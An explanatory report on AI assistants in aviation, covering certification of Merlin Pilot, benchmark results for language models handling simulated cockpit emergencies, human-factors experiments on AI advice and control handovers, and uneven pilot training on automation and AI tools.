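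Merlin Pilot is not yet certified. In August, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and automatic radio system had reached the stage where New Zealand's regulator confirms that the developer has tested the software against its requirements. It said it had also agreed with the regulator on what evidence would show that the system's AI-based language processing was safe. *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company received a New Zealand certificate later that month. The certificate lets Merlin approve certain aircraft design changes internally but does not certify Merlin Pilot.

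The August announcement names only one use of machine learning, language processing. A system can use a trained network to interpret radio calls and ordinary programmed software to move the controls, so an autonomous landing by an "AI pilot" is not necessarily evidence about learned flight control. Garmin's Autoland, which already lands small aircraft in emergencies, shows that automation can fly a whole approach without being an AI assistant in this sense.

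EASA expects pilot assistance and human–AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners in about 2050, while the FAA, the American regulator, gives no dates, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The FAA plans to introduce AI through its existing certification processes. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for making aviation AI trustworthy, which covers human factors as well as software.

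### How a learned system can be wrong

The MD-88 captain could have learned the rule that took his aircraft past 5,000 feet, and the rule would have worked the same way the next day. A machine-learning system may give its user fewer consistent rules to learn.

An AI assistant can recommend the wrong action and give a convincing reason for it. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, usually partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A trained network can also perform poorly in conditions that its training examples did not cover, sometimes with high reported confidence. Pilots can check which mode an autopilot is in, but no display label shows them when conditions such as haze differ from those in the training data.

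Learned systems share the problems of older automation. They can receive false sensor readings, and their pilots can get out of practice, lose track of what the system is doing, or show automation bias by following its advice despite contrary evidence.

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. All four were open to AI assistance. Their main worry was that it would help when a flight went to plan but become a burden when the situation exceeded its abilities, for example by producing alerts that the pilot then had to dismiss. One pilot said a captain can set expectations with a young co-pilot by talking to them, but asked of the AI, "How does it tell how good it is?" Four interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but how an AI conveys its abilities to the pilot matters in every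 handover.

### Language models and emergency procedures

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The 73 tasks included engine failures, fires and electrical faults. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. It could read instruments and operate switches in a simulated cockpit through software commands. It had no emergency checklist and had to recall the procedure from its training.

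Some conditions were hidden, such as whether a fire was still burning, and the model could change them only by taking the right steps. A run succeeded if the model met every goal taken from the aircraft's handbook without breaking any of the task's safety rules. Each model attempted each task three times.

| Model | Succeeded | Succeeded in all three runs of a task | Broke no safety rule | Met the critical goals but not all the others | Switch settings that achieved nothing |
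|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% | 29.2% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% | 39.3% | 18.9% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% | 38.8% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% | 50.2% | 10.4% |
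| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% | 53.9% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% | 36.5% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% | 40.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 48.4% | 8.2% |

Across all the models, 1,604 of the 2,628 runs failed. In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other items undone. In almost a third, it missed a critical goal. In only 20 runs, the model completed the task but broke a safety rule.

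In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. Having seen the assistant do a procedure correctly would therefore be a poor guide for a pilot to whether it would do so again.

The electrical fire in the Cessna was especially hard, and nine models never completed it. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery armed, reasoning that this was its normal position. The simulated fire could not go out while the battery was on. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and it showed an electrical fire each time. In its reasoning text, the model suggested that the light might stay on until something reset it. It opened the cabin vents and restored electrical power, both of which the handbook forbids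 until the fire is out, and then ended the task with the warning still showing.

The models shared at least some of these mistakes. All four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues studied in detail had runs in which they opened the vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was on, which is sensible in general but wrong for this aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 40% of the 20 tasks from procedures where models shared reasons for a mistake like this, and on 80% of a comparison set. Using a second language model to check the first may therefore help less than it seems, because both can make the same mistake, much as two frozen Pitot probes can outvote the one that works.

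A real cockpit product's success rate could be higher or lower than 72.6%. A real assistant could have access to the checklist, which might prevent many of the omissions. But the simulated cockpit changed only when the model operated something, so a fire did not spread while the model generated its answer.

The benchmark also cannot measure whether a pilot would recover from the model's mistakes, because no pilot took part. The imaginary captain gave one instruction at the start and never spoke again. For a given kind of emergency, the chance of an uncorrected mistake is:

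P(AI makes a mistake) × P(pilot does not correct it | AI makes a mistake)

AeroCopilotBench estimates how often an assistant is wrong, but not how often pilots miss its mistakes. That depends on how convincing the mistake is, how much time there is and how closely the pilot checks, and people check less when a machine usually works. As an invented example, suppose one assistant is wrong 25% of the time and its wary pilots catch 95% of the mistakes, while another is wrong 5% of the time and its trusting pilots catch 60%. Mistakes go uncorrected in 1.25% of cases with the first assistant and 2% with the second, so a higher benchmark score does not guarantee a safer crew.

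### Pilots given right and wrong advice

Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so wrong advice is dangerous. In a 2001 icing experiment, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no assistance, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that gave instructions for responding to it.

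Accurate information helped, whether the display described the problem or gave commands. Pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no assistance, especially when the display gave commands. A pilot told "ice on the tail" still has to think about the response and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving that way, while a pilot told what to do can act without that step.

John McGuirl and Sarter (2006) then studied a similar aid, based on a neural network, with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the estimate had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Showing pilots this kind of estimate partly solves the problem of how to convey an AI's reliability, provided the estimate is accurate. If the network were overconfident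 in unfamiliar conditions, it would mislead pilots who had learned to use the estimate.

FOCUS, an AI cockpit assistant from the European research project HAIKU, is meant to recognise startle from a pilot's physiological and behavioural signs and direct the pilot's attention to the information that matters. Startle is hard to recognise. Heart rate alone is a poor guide, as Landman's stall experiment suggested, so an assistant relying on it could interrupt a pilot who was coping well. Even a correct prompt could do harm if it came while the pilot was lowering the nose, as premature callouts seem to have done for some pilots using the COOL routine.

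### Who decides when control changes hands

An assistant that takes over tasks must also give them back. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory tested two ways of doing this with 24 Army aviators. The aviators kept a target centred, responded to warning lights, managed fuel and answered radio calls in a desktop simulation. The software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress and could take over a task when the estimate was too high or return one when it was too low. It was ordinary programmed software, used in place of a future system that would sense the pilot's state.

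Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In the "voluntary" sessions, the software suggested a change and the aviator decided. In the "forced" sessions, it took or returned tasks by itself. In half the sessions, a "transparent" display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a change. In the other half, an "opaque" display showed only the automation switches.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
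|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Noticing the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding what had happened (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what came next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Time spent looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

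Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload, opaque displays improved awareness, and voluntary handovers improved both awareness and trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers. This reverses part of the laboratory's earlier advice. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024), Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues had recommended that automation explain its decisions.

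The averages do not support such a clear case against transparency. Self-rated workload hardly differed between displays. Only two individual workload measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights, and both averages were better with the transparent display. The aviators also predicted what came next better with that display. With the opaque display, they had better understanding and looked back at the target and fuel tasks more often, which the researchers count as a sign of awareness. The conclusion comes from a statistical method that combines many measures into one score, and it may not have correctly accounted for whether high or low values were better on each measure. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, designers should not remove explanations because of this study.

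The finding on voluntary handovers is firmer. Average understanding rose from about 0.64 to 0.84 when the aviators controlled the change, although they noticed slightly less about the current state. The effect on trust is less clear. Questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly, and the clearest evidence was that aviators looked less at the automated fuel task after a voluntary handover. The researchers interpreted this as healthy trust, but the software was set to perform at only about 80%, so looking less could equally be complacency.

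The experiment shows how a choice about handovers can affect awareness. It does not show how fast pilots recover, because the aviators did not have to respond to a sudden failure or maintain a flight path.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose an AI is landing an airliner in haze, using a camera to find the runway, while two pilots supervise. The aircraft is at 500 feet and descending at 700 feet per minute. If the approach goes wrong, the pilots must begin a go-around by 200 feet, which the aircraft will reach in about 26 seconds.

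1. **The AI detects its limit.** The camera's estimate of the runway's position starts to drift. The software compares it with satellite navigation and takes ten seconds to establish that they disagree.
2. **It warns the pilots.** An alarm and a message take two seconds.
3. **It transfers the task.** The AI stops steering. The trim and engine power stay where it left them.
4. **The pilot checks.** The pilot flying takes the controls and compares the instruments with the view outside.
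5. **The pilot acts.** The pilot continues by hand or goes around.

The time left for the pilot is:

time until action is too late − time to detect − time to warn

If detection takes ten seconds, the pilot here has about 14 seconds left. That might be enough, since the pilots in Landman's study averaged 4.1 seconds in the unexpected stall and the captain of Lion Air flight 610 took about 11 seconds to start trimming. If detection took 20 seconds, the pilot would have about four.

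The most dangerous case is when the pilots get no warning. If the network continues to assign high confidence to a false runway position and no independent source contradicts it, the pilots must notice the drift themselves while monitoring a system that has landed well hundreds of times.

Pilots can also have enough time to take over but too little information. A pilot who sees "AI unavailable" knows who must fly but not what went wrong. At Nagoya, disconnecting the autopilots left the stabilizer almost fully nose-up, and an AI could likewise hand over an aircraft in a state its pilots do not expect. If the AI has been handling the radio, the pilots also need to know what it has agreed with the controller. The 2024 review by the Army laboratory recommends clear signals of when and why control is changing, with ample warning, but a system can give it only for limits it detects early.

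A safe default leaves the pilot less to work out. In this example, the crew can go around without knowing why the camera failed. The crews who kept their A330s and A340s under control without reliable airspeed did something similar. A late handover would be much less dangerous if the AI left the aircraft stable, properly trimmed and high enough than if it kept control until the last moment.

### When there is no second pilot

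Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. EASA's research found that, with current cockpit designs, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, according to AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft*. In the United States, congressional report language directs that FAA funding should not support smaller crews on scheduled airlines. AVweb expects systems such as Merlin Pilot to assist pilots at first, and suggests they might enter service sooner on small cargo aircraft that can already be flown by one pilot.

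Resting crew cannot always return in time. The captain of Air France flight 447 came back about 100 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. Two other pilots were at the controls, so having a second person there does not guarantee recovery. But on Lion Air flight 43, the captain was free to work on the fault because the first officer was flying.

An AI could take over some of that work, and AeroCopilotBench tested language models in a similar role. The best model completed under three-quarters of the procedures fully and safely, though it had no checklist. A lone pilot would have to fly the aircraft, judge whether the assistant had really finished, and notice any switch it had left in the wrong position.

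## Uneven training on automation and AI tools

A pilot's ability to catch an AI assistant's mistakes depends partly on what the pilot has learned about the assistant. Training on conventional, programmed cockpit automation varies between airlines, instructors and types of flying, and almost all the evidence of uneven training concerns these systems. The evidence on AI tools consists mainly of interviews, opinions and proposals. No known study links uneven AI training to aviation accidents.

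### Where the differences arise

An airline pilot who moves to a new aircraft model takes a type course, an approved programme of classes and simulator sessions that ends in a check. These courses vary partly because the aircraft differ. Woods and Sarter noted that modes with the same purpose have different names on different flight decks. Course length also depends on what the pilot flew before, as with the 737 pilots who qualified on the MAX through computer-based training.

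An American first officer usually needs 1,500 flying hours, or somewhat fewer after military or university training, while a European one can join an airline with roughly 200. It is unclear which group understands automation better. In Mauro and colleagues' study of pilots' explanations, neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the answers.

Private flying is less standardised. Most light aircraft in the United States do not require a type course, so a private pilot may learn to use a sophisticated autopilot from whichever instructor is available. For its survey *State of Flight Training 2026* (2026), the simulator manufacturer Redbird Flight asked students whether their flight instructor had used a syllabus. In 2025, 53% said yes, down from 68% the year before, and 37% said no, up from 21%. Nearly three-quarters had more than one main instructor that year.

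AVweb reported that the survey had 1,180 responses, about 89% of them from the United States. These included flight schools, instructors and examiners, so fewer people answered the question about the syllabus. A syllabus may also include little about automation. Still, a student who changes instructors without a syllabus could easily miss a topic or learn two versions of it.

### Recipes and basic modes

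The training managers who spoke to Woods and Sarter in the 1990s taught only a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in airline service. They also used recipe training, which gives pilots a fixed sequence of actions for each common task. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one manager as saying, "We are forced to rely on recipe training much more than anyone likes."

Recipes save time and keep students from being overwhelmed, but they work only when the aircraft is in the state they were written for, and a pilot who knows only the recipe cannot predict when it will fail. In the MD-88 example, setting the altitude and then selecting vertical speed would have worked at 8,000 feet, but at 9,600 feet it cancelled the level-off.

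Airlines also chose different modes as "basic", so two pilots could pass courses on the same aircraft model but know different parts of its automation. Courses left the other modes for later, so pilots learned the hardest parts on their own. Woods and Sarter thought this could work if the basic modes gave pilots a coherent foundation and the airline encouraged and checked further learning. But they saw economic pressure against it. When training methods improved, airlines tended to shorten the course instead of teaching more in the same time.

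These accounts explain why gaps arise, but Woods and Sarter did not count how many airlines trained this way, and their conversations are almost 30 years old.

### What auditors found at nine airlines

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, examined how the FAA oversaw automation training. The auditors picked nine American carriers at random from 81, interviewed managers and pilots, and reviewed 19 plans for initial simulator training.

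| What the auditors looked for | Number |
|---|---|
| Simulator plans that specifically mentioned pilot monitoring | 5 of 19 |
| Airlines that covered monitoring in lessons on teamwork and decision-making | 8 of 9 |
| Airlines that analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines that discouraged hand flying in normal conditions | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines whose initial simulator training specified time for manual flying | 0 of 9 |

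One airline told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Another encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator, while a third emphasised hand flying for first officers. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

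The auditors did not test anyone's skill, and an instructor may teach monitoring even if the plan doesn't mention it. The audit is better evidence that policies differed than of how common each policy was, because nine airlines are too few for precise estimates. If two of nine discouraged hand flying, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

The auditors asked the FAA to define measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring, and to set standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual flying practice. The FAA refused to base training on measures but promised to define monitoring duties by the end of January 2017, and it published guidance on them that month. For manual flying, it cited a rule it had made in 2013, but the auditors replied that the FAA had not shown how the rule would give pilots enough practice.

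Airlines had to comply with that rule by 2019, and its simulator exercises now set a common minimum for manual flying. Without a repeat of the audit, we cannot tell whether airlines now teach monitoring more consistently.

### What young pilots say about their training

For *Investigating Young Pilots’ Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, Bender, Hayden and their colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 pilots at an earlier stage of their careers. All were men aged 19 to 27, recruited through a university in the southeastern United States. Four were instrument instructors and seven were pilots in training. They had between 158 and 2,500 flying hours, with a median of 283.

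The researchers asked the trainees 12 questions about their training, the challenges they had faced, what could be improved and what they had learned. They asked the instructors 14 questions about how they taught automation and what students found difficult. The study describes these topics but does not include the questions themselves. The study covers autopilots, flight management systems and electronic displays, not AI.

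The instructors' estimates of the time they spent on automation in the instrument course ranged from five to ten hours, and they said learning it was largely up to the student. Some trainees had received no formal training on automation, and others found their training inconsistent or short on detail. They had trouble programming the equipment, checking it in flight and moving between aircraft with different systems.

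The trainees nevertheless felt prepared to take over by hand. Six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation if they had difficulty with it, although the discussion section lists all seven. Disconnecting is often sensible, but the crews in Trippe and Mauro's reports frequently recovered by choosing a simpler mode or correcting an entry, which requires knowing the system. The instructors were less confident and complained that students relied too much on automation or thought they understood it when they didn't.

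The interviews measured how prepared the trainees felt, not how well they could fly or manage the automation. A 2010 study of 30 experienced American airline pilots, cited by the DOT Office of Inspector General, shows how much the two can differ. Eighty percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to use only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, depending on the manoeuvre, below the FAA's standard of 4.

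### AI tools outside the approved course

Most pilots probably first use AI on a phone or tablet rather than in the cockpit's own equipment. Apps now help with route planning, weather briefings and summaries of official notices about hazards and closures. According to iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?*, some of these apps use general-purpose models that many pilots already use every day. Flight schools are also adopting different study tools. Ryan's *Sling Pilot Academy Announces Rollout of Flight Training AI* reports on Sling and on schools in Texas and Arizona.

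A pilot can start using an AI tool without a course, a manual or a check, and its developer may update the model without the pilot knowing what has changed. In a type course, instructors teach a known aircraft from approved manuals, and an examiner tests the pilot. Pilots may still not understand everything the aircraft does, as happened when the MCAS function was left unexplained, but the airline and the regulator can correct the course and the manuals.

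An informal tool could also spread a wrong idea about ordinary automation. Suppose a student asks a chatbot what happens if a pilot selects a new altitude during altitude capture. The correct answer varies by autopilot. On the one Degani and Heymann studied, it depends on an altitude the pilot cannot see. A fluent general answer could be right for the training aircraft but wrong for the student's first airliner. This risk is plausible but has not been documented as a cause of an accident.

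Restricting an AI tool's sources should help. The US Air Force was developing a study assistant, IP GPT, using only aviation publications, official instructions and regulatory guidance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Developing AI Chatbot for Student Pilots*. Such a model could still misstate a procedure or confuse two aircraft. Whatever tool a pilot uses, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight and, under American rules, must consider all available information (NBAA, 2026).

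There appears to be no representative survey of how many airline pilots use AI tools or what training they have had. For the Turkish study *Havacılık sektöründe yapay zekâ*, Okan (2026) interviewed 28 pilots, chosen because they were easy to reach, about AI in aviation. Most expected no difficulty adapting to it, though pilots also mentioned complacency and fading skills as possible harms. Like the American trainees' confidence, this expectation is weak evidence of how well they would catch an AI's mistakes.

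### How uneven training could lead to an error

The proposed route from uneven training to an error has four steps, and the evidence for them is patchy.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Different training leads pilots to expect different things from a tool. | Not tested for AI. Mauro and colleagues found no clear link for programmed automation. |
| Pilots with different expectations check the tool differently. | Partly tested. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. |
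| Each pilot misreads what the other has checked. | Indirect. Boeing 737 pilots often called out a mode before looking at its label, but the study did not compare pilots with different training. |
| The pilots disagree about when to override the tool. | Not tested. |

In a hypothetical example, a crew are flying to an airport where the last 600 metres of a 2,500-metre runway are closed. An AI tool has summarised the official notices and left out the closure. The captain learned on a course that the tool can omit things. The first officer taught himself to use it and believes it compares its summary with the landing calculation.

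1. Before departure, the first officer reads the summary and says, "Notices checked."
2. The captain thinks he has read the original notices, so she doesn't read them herself.
3. They calculate that they need 2,050 metres to land, including a safety margin, and believe they have 450 metres to spare.
4. At 1,000 feet on the approach, the controller mentions that only 1,900 metres are available.
5. The captain wants to go around. The first officer trusts the tool, thinks the controller's information is out of date and suggests continuing. At 700 feet per minute, they will reach 200 feet in a little over a minute.

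Suppose the captain normally reads the original notices on 90% of flights and the first officer on 50%, independently of each other. Both would miss the closure 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5). If seeing "Notices checked" leads the captain to read them on only 20% of flights, both would miss the closure 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5).

If two pilots with the first officer's habits checked independently, both would miss it 25% of the time. Different training can therefore make a crew safer, if each pilot knows what the other has done. In this example, the first officer could have prevented the misunderstanding by saying that he had read only the summary. Identical training would not help if it taught every pilot to trust the tool too much.

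### What pilots' groups, researchers and regulators propose

In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA published a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want AI to offer pilots options instead of a single answer, to show how it selected them and how confident it is, and to leave the choice to the pilot. Their training proposals cover critical thinking, intuition and decisions under stress. They also want "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

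The icing experiments partly support the emphasis on options and confidence, because wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions of the problem. Pilots' associations have an interest in preserving pilots' authority, though this does not make their argument wrong. The training proposals are too general for an examiner to use, because they set no task or pass mark.

In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) propose putting crews in scenarios where an AI behaves ambiguously, then assessing whether the pilots notice, say what doesn't fit, manage their workload and check or challenge the AI's recommendation. They would add these exercises to existing competency-based and evidence-based training, and train instructors for them. They note that regulators have no shared list of competencies for working with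 AI.

Their paper proposes the training but reports no data from pilots, so it isn't evidence that the training works. Some of their scenarios would have no clear right answer, so they could prompt useful discussion afterwards but would be a poor basis for passing or failing a pilot.

Regulators have focused more on the systems. EASA (2026) includes training under "human oversight", along with alerts, override, recovery and clear responsibility. It warns that people may trust an AI too much or too little, and asks whether the pilot's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI were still proposals in September 2026.

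EASA also suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be formally qualified if people rely on the output without that check. The distinction is sensible, but in the runway example each pilot could think the other was verifying the output. The suggested rule also doesn't cover a private pilot using a chatbot at home.

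In the United States, the FAA's safety team offers *ASCEND 2026* (2026), an informal roundtable on using AI in flight training. The discussion covers topics such as accuracy and overreliance but does not test participants' competence.

### What a minimum standard would test

A minimum standard for AI tools would have to test what pilots do, since their confidence is a poor guide. It could require a pilot to:

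- say what information the tool uses, what it leaves out and whether it has changed since the last check
- find a believable mistake by using an independent source
- accept correct advice without wasting time on unnecessary checks
- tell the other pilot exactly what they have and haven't verified
- stop using the tool and continue safely, with limited time and other work to do

Examiners would need to score two kinds of mistake:

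catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

false rejection rate = correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations

A pilot can catch every mistake by rejecting all of the tool's advice, but then gets no benefit from it. A pilot who accepts all of it never rejects good advice but misses every mistake. The acceptable balance between missing mistakes and rejecting good advice would depend on the task, because missing a runway closure is worse than reading a few extra notices.

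The test should not reveal which recommendations are wrong, since experiments on surprise suggest that pilots do worse when they don't know what is coming. It also needs enough cases. A pilot who catches 80% of mistakes would catch all of them in a five-mistake test only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so requiring a perfect score would fail many reasonably careful pilots.

Airlines could include such cases in their regular simulator sessions. Private pilots in the United States must complete a review with an instructor every two years, and the instructor could use part of it to give them an AI briefing that omits one important notice.
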